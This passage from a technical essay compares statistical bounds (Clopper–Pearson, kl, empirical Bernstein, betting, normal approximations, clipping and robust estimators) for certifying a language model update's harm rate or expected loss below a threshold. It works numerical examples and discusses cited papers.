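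U = Beta⁻¹(1 − β; x + 1, N − x)

They point out that the beta distribution is used only to compute the bound and is not a prior on the harm rate. With x = 20 and N = 1,000, the formula gives U ≈ 0.029. The update passes comfortably, although it failed under Hoeffding's inequality on the same data.

The exact bound can hardly be improved. It gives the earlier limit of 38 harmful replies in 1,000. A rule that also passed models with 39 would certify some unsafe models more than 5% of the time, so any valid rule of the form "pass if the count is low enough" must be at least as strict.

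Pu and colleagues use the exact bounds in their own acceptance test. Their system edits the written instructions that a language model follows when it grades students' answers. The model's parameters stay fixed, but the logic of the test is the same. The system adopts an edit only if an upper bound on the share of correct decisions that turn wrong is at most 8% and a lower bound on the share of targeted errors that get fixed is at least 80%.

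### Graded losses with low variance

Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply to a loss that can take values between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score. A developer could turn the score into a yes/no loss by choosing a cut-off, but the certificate would then cover the rate of replies scoring above it rather than the average score.

One bound that handles both kinds of loss is the kl inequality, which Seldin recommends over Hoeffding's because it is always at least as tight. It uses the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far an observed rate is from a possible true rate:

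kl(φ̂‖p) = φ̂ ln(φ̂/p) + (1 − φ̂) ln((1 − φ̂)/(1 − p))

The upper bound is the largest p for which kl(φ̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/β)/N. It has no closed formula, but a computer can find it by bisection. In the running example, the bound is 0.033. Seldin describes the further gain from the exact binomial calculation as minor.

The kl bound is tight when the average is near 0 or 1, because a loss between 0 and 1 cannot vary much there. It is loose when the average is moderate and the losses cluster closely around it, because its proof, like Hoeffding's, replaces the loss with a yes/no loss that has the same average and the largest variance possible for that average. Even if every reply scored exactly 0.5, the kl bound would add a margin that shrinks only as 1/√N.

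The empirical Bernstein bound uses the variance that the sample shows. Maurer and Pontil start from Bennett's inequality, replace the unknown σ with their upper bound for it, and divide the allowed error between the two statements. For losses between 0 and 1, after they simplify the constants, the margin is

√(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where V is the sample variance, s². The second term covers the possibility that V is too small. For the running example the two terms are 0.012 and 0.009, which gives an upper bound of 0.041. The developer can certify the update, with a guarantee that putting s into Chebyshev's formula could not provide.

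The gain is larger for a graded loss. Suppose 1,000 replies have toxicity scores averaging 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Hoeffding's bound is 0.339 and the kl bound is 0.336, but the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.313. But its second term makes it a poor choice for small tests. With 2 harmful replies in 100 prompts, it is 0.145 and Hoeffding's is 0.142.

For a loss with a few fixed levels, such as a judge's score from 1 to 5, Seldin describes another approach, the split-kl inequality. It breaks the score into yes/no questions ("is it at least 2?", "is it at least 3?"), bounds the rate of "yes" answers to each with the kl inequality, and adds the results, weighted by the size of each step. With K questions, each bound gets an error allowance of β/K, which loosens the bounds only slightly when K is small.

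### Betting against the threshold

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) derives bounds from an imaginary game. To test whether the true average could be m, a gambler bets repeatedly against it, at odds that would be fair if m were correct. If the gambler makes a lot of money, m is probably wrong.

For an acceptance test, the only value that the gambler has to bet against is δ. With losses between 0 and 1, a simple version of the game goes as follows:

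1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before looking at example i, choose a stake λᵢ between 0 and 1/(1 − δ). The choice may depend on earlier results but not on this one.
3. Observe the loss φᵢ and multiply the wealth by 1 + λᵢ(δ − φᵢ).
4. After N examples, certify the update if the wealth is at least 1/β.

The upper limit on the stake keeps the wealth from becoming negative. If the model is unsafe, its expected loss L is above δ, and each round multiplies the wealth by 1 + λᵢ(δ − L) on average, which is at most 1. The expected final wealth is then at most 1, however the gambler chooses the stakes. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the final wealth is 1/β or more is at most β.

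In the running example with a constant stake of 0.5, each harmless reply multiplies the wealth by 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025, and each harmful reply by 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525. After 980 harmless and 20 harmful replies, the wealth is about 82,000, well above the required 20, so the update passes the test.

To get an upper bound on the harm rate, the developer repeats the calculation with other values in place of δ and finds the smallest one at which the wealth reaches 20. With a stake of 0.5, the bound is 0.033. Changing the stake has little effect on the bound. A stake of 0.25 gives 0.035, and the best constant stake, about 0.40, gives 0.0328, which is also the kl bound. But the developer has to fix the stake, or a rule for choosing it, before seeing the results it applies to.

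*On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are special cases of betting. In Hoeffding's version, each example multiplies the gambler's wealth by exp(λ(δ − φᵢ) − λ²/8). When the true average is exactly δ, this factor usually has a mean below 1, so the gambler loses money on average. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use games that are exactly fair in this case, which removes one source of slack, and they adapt the stakes to the variance seen so far.

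They also give an adaptive bound with an explicit formula, a variant of the empirical Bernstein bound. In its one-sided form the upper bound is

U = [Σ λᵢφᵢ + ln(1/β) + Σ (φᵢ − μᵢ₋₁)² (−ln(1 − λᵢ) − λᵢ)] / Σ λᵢ

where the sums run over all N examples and μᵢ₋₁ is a running estimate of the average from the examples before i. The stake is

λᵢ = √(2 ln(1/β)/(N vᵢ₋₁))

or a cap such as 0.5 if that is smaller, and vᵢ₋₁ is a running estimate of the variance. Before any data arrive, the estimates start at 1/2 for the average and 1/4 for the variance. The stakes are therefore cautious at first and grow if the losses turn out to vary little.

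On the running example, the betting bound depends slightly on the order of the replies, which the developer has to fix without looking at the losses, since choosing the most favourable order afterwards would invalidate the bound. If the harmful replies are spread evenly through the test, the bound is about 0.034, compared with 0.041 for Maurer and Pontil's formula. With many examples, the betting bound's margin approaches σ√(2 ln(1/β)/N), while Maurer and Pontil's has ln(2/β) in place of ln(1/β) and stays about 11% wider at β = 0.05. Betting bounds can also remain valid while a developer watches results come in, but a single test of fixed size does not use this advantage.

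### The running example under each bound

The table gives each upper bound for 20 harmful replies in 1,000 at β = 0.05. The last column shows how many harmful replies a model could give and still pass at δ = 0.05.

| Bound | Upper bound on the harm rate | Most harmful replies that still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, range only | 0.091 | none, even 0 fails |
| Cantelli, range only | 0.089 | none, even 0 fails |
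| Hoeffding | 0.059 | 11 |
| Chebyshev with variance p(1 − p) | 0.051 | 19 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.041 | 27 |
| Chebyshev, if σ = 0.14 were known | 0.040 | not a usable test |
| Betting, constant stake of 0.5 | 0.033 | 32 |
| kl inequality | 0.033 | 34 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.029 | 38 |

Hoeffding's test is far stricter than the developer asked for. A model with a true harm rate of 5% would give 11 or fewer harmful replies less than once in ten billion tests, although β allows one false certificate in 20. Because the test is so strict, good models often fail it. A model with a true rate of 2% almost always passes the exact test but passes Hoeffding's only about 2% of the time. Even a model with a true rate of 1% fails Hoeffding's test about 30% of the time.

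For a yes/no loss, a developer has little reason to use any bound but Clopper–Pearson. For a graded loss, the best bound depends on the variance, which the developer doesn't know when choosing the formula. A developer who computes several bounds and reports the lowest must divide β among them, as with several candidates.

### How many examples a certificate needs

Each margin can be turned around to give a sample size. If the developer expects the observed average to be some distance ε below δ, the number of examples needed is

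- σ²/(βε²) by Chebyshev's inequality, and 1 − β times as many by Cantelli's;
- (b − a)² ln(1/β)/(2ε²) by Hoeffding's.

For an observed harm rate of 2% and a threshold of 5%, ε is 0.03. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,665 prompts for this gap, and Chebyshev's requires 5,556 if the developer knows only the range. Under the exact bound, a model with 4 harmful replies in 200 passes.

The gap widens for strict thresholds. The best possible result is no harmful replies at all, and in that case the Clopper–Pearson bound simplifies to 1 − β^(1/N). It is at most δ when

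N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − δ)

which at β = 0.05 is roughly 3/δ. The next table shows how many prompts each bound needs if every reply is harmless.

| Threshold δ | Clopper–Pearson | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding | Chebyshev, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 174 | 600 | 2,000 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 862 | 14,979 | 50,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 8,609 | 1,497,867 | 5,000,000 |

Certifying a harm rate of at most one in a thousand takes about 3,000 harmless replies with the exact bound and about 1.5 million with Hoeffding's. Making the threshold ten times stricter multiplies the exact requirement by about ten and Hoeffding's by a hundred. Hoeffding's margin does not shrink as the rate approaches 0, even though the outcomes then vary less.

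Pu and colleagues use the zero-failure formula to check, before running a test, whether it could succeed. In their example, a certificate combines four statements, so each gets an error probability of 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Showing that an edit spoils at most 8% of correct decisions then requires at least 53 correct decisions, none of them spoiled. With a smaller sample, they label the edit "unsupported" rather than "rejected", because no result could have certified it.

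These are minimum sizes, and a developer who uses them will often reject a good model. A model with a true harm rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% threshold, has only a 22% chance of giving no harmful replies to 2,995 prompts. To raise its chance of passing to about 80%, the developer needs around 19,400 prompts and can then accept up to 12 harmful replies. With Hoeffding's inequality, the developer would need about 6 million prompts to accept a model with an observed rate of 0.05%.

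## Central limit approximations and where they fail

Researchers who put error bars on a language model's score mostly use the central limit theorem, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The theorem gives a small margin and requires neither a limited range nor a known standard deviation. But the error rate is only approximately β, and the approximation is worst when harm is rare.

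### The normal margin

Suppose the losses on N examples are i.i.d. with mean L and a finite standard deviation σ above zero. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of

√N(φ̂ − L)/σ

approaches the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as N grows. This is true whatever the distribution of the individual losses. Let z be the value that a standard normal quantity exceeds with probability β, which is 1.645 at β = 0.05. With many examples, then, φ̂ falls more than zσ/√N below L with probability close to β.

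The developer doesn't know σ, but the standard deviation s of the test losses approaches it as N grows. A result called Slutsky's theorem shows that putting s in place of σ leaves the limit unchanged, so the margin is

ε = z × s/√N

In the running example, s is 0.14 and the margin is 0.0073, which gives an upper bound of 0.027. This is close to the exact bound of 0.029 and well below the empirical Bernstein bound of 0.041. The margin also works well for graded losses. For the 1,000 toxicity scores with an average of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, it gives an upper bound of 0.303, compared with 0.313 from empirical Bernstein. The central limit approximation is attractive because its multiplier on σ/√N at β = 0.05 is only 1.645, compared with 4.5 for Chebyshev's inequality and 2.4 for the main term of Bennett's.

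Student's t variant allows for the error in s by replacing z with a slightly larger number from the t-distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. At β = 0.05 this number is 1.83 for 10 examples, 1.70 for 30 and 1.646 for 1,000, so the replacement makes no visible difference to the running example. The t margin is exact at every N if the losses are normally distributed, and approximate otherwise. Bowyer and colleagues point out that exactness requires s to be independent of the average, but when every loss is 0 or 1, the average determines s.

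Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest using the normal margin for unbounded losses whose variance is unknown. They say it is effective in practice for large samples, but restrict their formal guarantees to bounded losses because the margin is only an asymptotic approximation.

### Why it is not a finite-sample guarantee

The central limit theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't guarantee an error rate of β at any particular sample size. For any one distribution of losses, the error rate gets close to β once the number of examples, N, is large enough, but how large depends on the distribution, which the developer doesn't know. *Can we have it all?* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2025) calls this limiting guarantee pointwise validity. A uniformly valid method brings the error rate close to β or below it at the same N for every distribution in a class. A non-asymptotically valid method,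 which is what a certificate needs, keeps the error rate at or below β for every distribution and every N.

When the loss is 0 or 1, the binomial distribution gives the true error rate of the normal margin. The table shows this rate for δ = 0.05 and β = 0.05.

| Held-out prompts | Most harmful replies that pass, normal margin | Most that pass, exact bound | Chance that the normal margin certifies a model just over 5% |
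|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | none, even 0 fails | 21% |
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 12% |
| 250 | 7 | 6 | 6.5% |
| 1,000 | 39 | 38 | 6.0% |

With 1,000 prompts, the developer who asked for a 5% error rate gets 6%, which many people would accept. With 100 prompts, the rate is more than double what the developer asked for. Using Student's t doesn't change any of the four limits.

The errors exceed 5% because, as with Chebyshev's formula, s tends to be too low in the same samples as φ̂. A standard correction, the first term of an Edgeworth expansion, estimates the error rate at β = 0.05 as

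0.05 + 0.11 × γ/√N

The skewness γ is the average of (φ − L)³ divided by σ³, and it is large and positive when high losses are rare. At a harm rate of 5%, γ is 4.1, and the formula predicts 6.4% for 1,000 prompts. The excess shrinks as 1/√N, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many examples. The formula is itself an approximation, so a developer can't use it as a bound.

Derumigny and colleagues prove that a confidence set for the rate of a yes/no loss cannot both be valid at every N and have an error rate that approaches β uniformly over all rates. Very small rates make this impossible. If the harm rate is 2/N, the test produces two harmful replies on average however large N is, and the distribution of that count never becomes normal. The exact bound therefore always has some slack, which is unavoidable given its guarantee.

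### What the Berry–Esseen bound would cost

The Berry–Esseen theorem limits how far the normal approximation can be wrong at a given N. He and Cheng (2026) state it in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*. Let ρ be the average of |φ − L|³ divided by σ³. Then for every x,

|Pr(√N(φ̂ − L)/σ ≤ x) − Φ(x)| ≤ Cρ/√N

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal quantity is at most x. The constant C = 0.469 works for every distribution and every N, and no constant below 0.4097 can. For losses with only two values, 0.4097 is enough. Shevtsova (2011), in *On the absolute constants in the Berry–Esseen type inequalities*, gives another form of the limit, 0.33554(ρ + 0.415)/√N, which is smaller when ρ is large.

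A developer can turn this into a valid test by subtracting the Berry–Esseen term from β and choosing z from the remainder. If δ = 0.05 and the loss is 0 or 1, a model exactly at the threshold has σ = √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.218 and ρ ≈ 4.15, so neither has to be estimated. With 1,000 prompts, Shevtsova's term is 0.0485, which leaves only 0.0015 of β = 0.05. The multiplier z rises from 1.645 to 2.96, and a model passes only if it gives at most 29 harmful replies. The running example still passes, but the exact bound allows up to 38 harmful replies.

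With fewer than about 940 prompts, the Berry–Esseen term alone exceeds 0.05, so the Berry–Esseen test cannot certify a model, however large the margin. The exact bound can certify a model with 59 prompts. At δ = 0.001, the Berry–Esseen test needs at least 46,000 prompts, compared with about 3,000 for the exact bound.

For a graded loss, ρ and σ are also both unknown. A few huge losses can dominate ρ, and a sample may contain none of them. Derumigny and colleagues widen the normal interval so that it is valid at every N, but the user must supply an upper limit on the kurtosis, the average of (φ − L)⁴ divided by σ⁴. Their intervals approach the normal interval as N grows. This doesn't contradict their impossibility result for yes/no losses, because the kurtosis of such a loss grows without limit as the rate approaches 0.

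Sharper constants would help only slightly. He and Cheng prove that 0.4097 is valid for all distributions once N reaches 2 × exp(10¹⁷), a number with about 43 quadrillion digits. Whether it is valid at every N remains open. Even if it is, using it instead of 0.469 would shrink the correction by only an eighth.

A more promising option is to build finite-sample bounds whose width approaches that of the normal margin. Austern and Mackey (2022) do this for bounded losses in *Efficient Concentration with Gaussian Approximation*, without requiring a known variance. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) addresses the same problem for unbounded losses. These methods matter mainly for graded losses, because the exact bound already covers yes/no losses.

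### A hundred replies with no harm

The normal margin fails when the test finds no harmful replies, because s is then 0 and so is the margin. Chebyshev's margin fails in the same way if s replaces σ. A model with a true harm rate of 1% has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of giving no harmful replies to 100 prompts. The developer would then certify it at any positive threshold.

If δ is just under 1%, this model is unsafe, and the developer certifies it at least 37% of the time, although the allowed rate is 5%. Stricter thresholds make this worse. At δ = 0.001, a model just over the threshold gives 100 harmless replies about 90% of the time. At β = 0.05, the exact bound after 100 harmless replies is 0.030, so this result can't support any threshold below 3%.

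Refusing to certify a model when the test finds no harmful replies would not solve the problem, because most wrong certifications happen when the test finds some. In the table's row for 100 prompts, the developer wrongly certifies a model 12% of the time, and in nearly all of those cases the test finds one or two harmful replies.

More prompts don't help if the threshold becomes stricter at the same pace. The error rate is again 37% with 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.001, and with 10,000 prompts and δ = 0.0001. For rare harms, a better guide than N is N × δ, the average number of harmful replies from a model at the threshold. That number is 1 in these cases and 50 in the running example, where the error rate is 6%.

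### A rare, very large loss

In the zero-harm case, the developer can at least tell from the standard deviation of 0 that something is wrong. With a graded loss, the approximation can fail without any such sign. Suppose a model handles purchases for a company, and the loss is the money it wastes on each one. For most purchases, the loss is between $0 and $2, with an average of $1 and a standard deviation of $0.50. Once in 10,000 purchases, the model makes a mistake that costs $100,000. The expected loss is then about $11 per purchase.

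A test of 1,000 purchases contains no such mistake about 90% of the time. In those cases, the developer sees an average near $1 and a standard deviation near $0.50, and computes an upper bound of about $1.03. With a threshold of $2, the developer certifies the model about 90% of the time, although the model's expected loss is more than five times the threshold.

The developer cannot tell from those 1,000 results that the normal approximation is poor. The true σ is about $1,000, which is 2,000 times the observed value, and ρ is about 100. The developer would need roughly 450,000 examples to bring the Berry–Esseen term below 0.05. Even a test of that size would not protect against a mistake that is ten times rarer and ten times more costly, and so has the same expected loss.

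### The dispute over error bars

Models are often compared by score without error bars. To address this, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing standard errors from the central limit theorem. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. If the scores on N questions have standard deviation s, the standard error is s/√N, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. Miller says this applies when the scores have finite variance and the number of questions is large. He considers bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the test results, unnecessary in simple cases.

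Much of Miller's advice is about questions whose scores are not independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller therefore recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations between questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one. If the running example's prompts were correlated to the same degree, its margin would grow from 0.007 to 0.022 and its upper bound would be 0.042. This correction may matter far more than the choice between z and t.

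He also suggests averaging several replies to each prompt, which removes some of the noise from the model's random choice of words. When prompt difficulty is spread evenly, two replies per prompt reduce the variance of the average by a third, and no number of replies can reduce it by more than two thirds. Only the N averages are independent, so the developer can't count each reply as a separate example. Because these averages can fall between 0 and 1, a finite-sample certificate needs a bound for graded losses.

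Bowyer and colleagues accept the case for error bars but argue against using the central limit theorem to compute them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. These small tests have become common because questions that need expert knowledge are expensive to write. They simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 sets of results for each accuracy with tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

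Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse on smaller tests and with bootstrapping. When questions came in groups, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave the right coverage on small tests. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range of 0 to 1.

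These numbers understate the problem for a safety certificate. The simulated accuracies were spread over the whole range, but developers want to certify harm rates close to 0, where the approximation is worst. The intervals were also two-sided, so misses in the harmless and dangerous directions counted equally. With 100 prompts and δ = 0.05, the one-sided error rate in the table is 12%.

For a yes/no score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but replaces the sample variance with p(1 − p) for each possible rate p, as in the improved version of Chebyshev's bound. This corrects most of the error. At δ = 0.05, the one-sided version allows the same number of harmful replies as the exact bound in all four rows of the table. But it is still an approximation, and its error rate can exceed δ. After 100 harmless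 replies its upper bound is 0.026, yet a model with a harm rate just above that gives 100 harmless replies 7% of the time.

The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that all rates are equally likely. Its upper limit equals the Clopper–Pearson bound for a test with one more harmless reply, so it falls just short of a guarantee. Bowyer and colleagues prefer both methods to Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide. That is reasonable if the interval only needs to be right 95% of the time on average over many models. But a certificate has to limit the error for every unsafe model, so the exact Clopper–Pearson bound is the better choice there.

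The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller asks for a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that the central limit theorem works well with thousands. They also say that no fixed cut-off separates safe sample sizes from unsafe ones, which is consistent with the importance of N × δ for rare harms. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which cites both papers, covers how to plan an evaluation's precision when the number of sources matters as well as the number of problems.

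### The normality assumption in High-Confidence Safe RLHF

The safety guarantee of Chittepu and colleagues assumes normality, which makes their t-test exact. They justify this assumption with the central limit theorem, which supports only an approximate guarantee, not a finite-sample one.

With 4,000 test examples and β = 0.1, the actual error rate is probably close to the nominal 10%. The Edgeworth correction adds about 0.002 × γ, where γ is the skewness of the cost distribution, so a fairly high skewness of 2 would raise the error rate to about 10.4%. Rare, extreme costs could make γ much larger, and the test sample might not include them. The 30 repetitions produced no failures, but they are too few to detect an increase of 0.4 percentage points.

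Replacing the t margin with Hoeffding's would remove the normality assumption, but the costs would need to lie in a fixed range from a to b. Chittepu and colleagues state no bounds for their cost scores, so the developer would have to impose them, and the certificate would then cover the average of the bounded scores.

The developer could use a larger margin in this case. With 4,000 examples and β = 0.1, Hoeffding's margin is 0.017(b − a) and the t margin is 0.020s. If the range is ten standard deviations wide, Hoeffding's margin is 0.17s, more than eight times the t margin. The empirical Bernstein margin for the same range is 0.056s. But the pessimistic training constraint leaves about half a standard deviation of room, so a candidate that met it would probably still pass with either Hoeffding's margin or the empirical Bernstein margin. The developer would then have a guarantee that doesn't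 depend on the shape of the cost distribution.

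## Clipping unbounded losses

Hoeffding's margin requires a loss of limited range, and Chebyshev's requires a known limit on the standard deviation. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no formula can give a useful guarantee at every sample size without such assumptions. The simplest option for a developer whose loss has no upper limit is to clip it, but the certificate then covers the clipped loss instead of the original one.

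### Why no test can certify an unbounded loss

Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, state the theorem in the one-sided form that fits a safety test. If a test certifies an unsafe model with probability at most β for every loss distribution with a finite mean, then it also certifies each safe model with probability at most β. When β is 5%, certifying 5% of models at random, without using the data, would do just as well.

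The proof compares two models. Suppose the test certifies some safe model with probability w. Now imagine a second model with the same losses, except that on each example it has a small probability η of an enormous loss. Because the loss has no upper limit, the enormous loss can be large enough to push the expected loss above δ, however small η is. With probability (1 − η)^N, none of the N test examples contains an enormous loss, and the results then look just like the safe model's. The test therefore certifies the unsafe model with probability at least (1 − η)^N × w. A valid test must keep this at or below β, so

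w ≤ β/(1 − η)^N

This holds for every η above 0. As η shrinks towards 0, the right-hand side approaches β, so w can be at most β.

The $100,000 mistake in the purchasing example is an enormous loss of this kind, and most tests of 1,000 purchases missed it.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses a similar mixture to show that if losses are unbounded in both directions, any valid confidence interval for the mean has infinite expected length. Assuming that the variance is finite doesn't help. *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* (Romano and Wolf, 2000) notes that the theorem holds even for distributions with finite moments of every order. The developer needs a specific numerical bound on the variance or the range.

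The distributions that cause the problem can be very simple. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) constructs one with only two values, zero and a large number. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), which covers estimating a system's average reward from simulated runs, points out that a rare event can dominate that average even when the system has finitely many states.

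The theorem applies only to certificates for the mean, so other certificates remain valid. For example, the Clopper–Pearson bound can certify how often losses exceed 10 without any assumption about their size, because each loss either exceeds 10 or doesn't. But the sample cannot show how large the losses above 10 might be.

### The clipped loss

The standard unbounded loss is cross-entropy, which developers usually minimise in a language model's initial training. On a single example, it equals −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 6.9 when p is 0.001, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0. A developer might use cross-entropy as a safety loss to measure how much probability an updated model still gives to approved refusals.

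Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues handle such losses by clipping them:

φ_clip = max(L, min(φ, U))

In this section, U is the cap and L is the floor, not the upper confidence bound and the expected loss. Clipping changes losses above U to U and losses below L to L, and leaves the rest unchanged. If U is 10, a cross-entropy of 25 becomes 10 and one of 6.9 stays the same.

If the original losses are i.i.d., the clipped losses are too, and they all lie between L and U. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies exactly, and with probability at least 1 − β

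E[φ_clip] ≤ φ̂_clip + (U − L)√(ln(1/β)/(2N))

where φ̂_clip is the average clipped loss in the test. This is true at every N and for every distribution of the original loss. Clipping also limits the standard deviation to (U − L)/2, so Chebyshev's inequality applies as well. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues did not need to clip anything in their own experiments, because accuracy already lies between 0 and 1.

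Raising low values to L cannot lower the mean, so if the mean with the floor is at most δ, the original mean is too. At worst, the floor makes the test too strict, and a floor of 0 has no effect on cross-entropy because it is never negative. The cap, however, lowers high values to U, so the clipped mean can be below δ even when the original mean is far above it.

### What the cap hides

Suppose a model has a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.001 and a loss of 0 otherwise. Its expected loss is 1, which exceeds the safety threshold of δ = 0.5, so the model is unsafe. If the developer clips the loss at U = 10, the rare loss counts as 10 and the mean clipped loss is 0.01, which is below the threshold.

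At β = 0.05, Hoeffding's margin for a range of 10 is 0.46 with 700 examples. The model passes if the test contains at most two of the large losses, which happens about 97% of the time. With 1,000 examples, the test can contain up to 11, so the model almost always passes. These certificates are correct because the clipped mean is below 0.5, and they are misleading only if someone takes them to be about the original loss.

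Clipping can hide large losses even when they occur in the test. At least one loss of 1,000 appears in 63% of tests with 1,000 examples. The unclipped average is then at least 1, which is twice the threshold, but the developer still certifies the clipped loss. A developer who clips should also check the unclipped average, because a high value is a clear warning even though a low one does not prove that the update is safe.

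A somewhat higher cap wouldn't solve the problem. The clipped mean in this example is 0.001 × U, so any cap below 500 leaves it under the threshold. A higher cap also makes the test more expensive. Even if every observed loss is 0, Hoeffding's inequality requires

N ≥ U² ln(1/β)/(2δ²)

which is 600 examples for a cap of 10 and about 60,000 for a cap of 100.

The difference between the two means has an exact formula:

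E[φ] = E[min(φ, U)] + ∫ P(φ > t) dt, with t running from U to infinity

A loss φ above U exceeds it by φ − U, the length of the interval from U to φ. The integral is the average of these lengths over all examples, with losses below U contributing nothing. In the example, P(φ > t) is 0.001 for every t from 10 up to 1,000 and 0 beyond that, so the integral is 0.99. Adding the clipped mean of 0.01 gives the true mean of 1.

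To certify the original loss, the developer needs an upper limit on this integral, and the Bahadur–Savage theorem implies that the sample alone can't supply one. If the loss has a known maximum M, the integral is at most

(M − U) × P(φ > U)

and the developer can bound the probability with Clopper–Pearson, using part of β. With M = 1,000 in the example, the developer would have to show that losses above 10 occur less than about once in 2,000 examples. The model's true rate is once in 1,000, so it would almost always fail, as it should.

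### Using a known second moment

A loss may have no known maximum, but the developer may know that the mean of its square, E[φ²], is at most some number v. For a nonnegative loss, this limits the missing term to v/(4U). The proof starts from a square, which can't be negative:

(φ − 2U)² ≥ 0

A loss φ exceeds the cap U by at most φ²/(4U), because expanding (φ − 2U)² ≥ 0 and dividing by 4U gives φ − U ≤ φ²/(4U). Taking means shows that clipping lowers the mean loss by at most E[φ²]/(4U). This bound is reached when every loss is either 0 or 2U.

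Adding the missing term to Hoeffding's margin, with a floor of 0, gives a total margin for the original loss of

U × h + v/(4U), where h = √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

A higher cap increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

U = ½√(v/h)

and the total margin is then √(vh). With 1,000 examples and β = 0.05, h is 0.0387. If v is 4, the best cap is 5.1 and each term is about 0.197, so the developer adds 0.393 to the average clipped loss. This margin shrinks only as N^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many examples.

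This combination doesn't use everything the developer knows, because Hoeffding's margin uses the cap but not v. The variance is never larger than E[φ²], so Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of √(v/(Nβ)) without clipping. Here that margin is 0.283, which is smaller than 0.393.

An exponential bound does better still. A certificate has to guard against a sample average that is too low. When losses can't be negative, a very low average is mostly due to rare large losses missing from the sample, and v limits how much those can add to the mean. For x ≥ 0, e^(−x) is at most 1 − x + x²/2. Putting this in place of Hoeffding's lemma in the proof of his inequality gives

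Pr(E[φ] − φ̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−Nε²/(2v))

and the margin is √(2v ln(1/β)/N), or 0.155 in the same example. A developer who knows v therefore doesn't need to clip a nonnegative loss to get a valid certificate. Clipping can still help a safe model pass, because a single very large loss in the test can push the unclipped average above the threshold.

v is hard to know. Estimating it from the test results brings back the original problem, because rare large losses affect the mean of the squares even more than they affect the mean. In the counterexample, the true value of E[φ²] is 1,000, but a sample with no large losses gives an estimate of 0. With v = 1,000 and 1,000 examples, the exponential margin is about 2.4, so the developer can't certify the model at δ = 0.5.

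### Estimators that resist outliers

Other estimators limit the influence of extreme values without a fixed cap. They also work for losses that can be negative, but they require a known upper bound on the standard deviation σ.

The median-of-means estimator divides the examples into k equal groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average of a group of m examples is more than 2σ/√m too low with probability at most 1/4. The median can be that far off only if at least half of the groups are. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to e^(−k/8), so k = 8 ln(1/β) groups are enough. The margin is then about

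σ√(32 ln(1/β)/N)

At β = 0.05 the developer needs 24 groups, and the margin is more than twice Chebyshev's. The method is worthwhile when β is small, because its margin grows only as √ln(1/β).

Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of large deviations gradually. It is the number m that solves

ψ(λ(φ₁ − m)) + … + ψ(λ(φ_N − m)) = 0

where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). For small deviations ψ(x) is close to x, so ordinary losses count almost as they would in an average. For large deviations it grows only logarithmically, so one enormous loss has little effect. The scale λ depends on σ, N and β, and with the best choice the margin is

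σ√(2 ln(1/β)/(N − 2 ln(1/β)))

The next table compares the margins with 1,000 examples for a nonnegative loss when the developer knows that E[φ²] is at most 4, which means that σ is at most 2.

| Method | Margin at β = 0.05 | Margin at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping at the best cap, with Hoeffding | 0.393 | 0.485 |
| Chebyshev, no clipping | 0.283 | 2.000 |
| Median of means | 0.625 | 0.970 |
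| Exponential bound, no clipping | 0.155 | 0.235 |
| Catoni | 0.155 | 0.237 |

The margins apply to different estimates, so a smaller margin doesn't always mean a lower upper bound. In the first row, the developer adds the margin to the clipped average, which may be lower than the ordinary average. Catoni's estimator has nearly the same margin as the exponential bound and is less sensitive to a single large loss. Its margin also shrinks when a tighter limit on σ is available. For example, a loss that is always close to 10 has a large second moment but a small variance.

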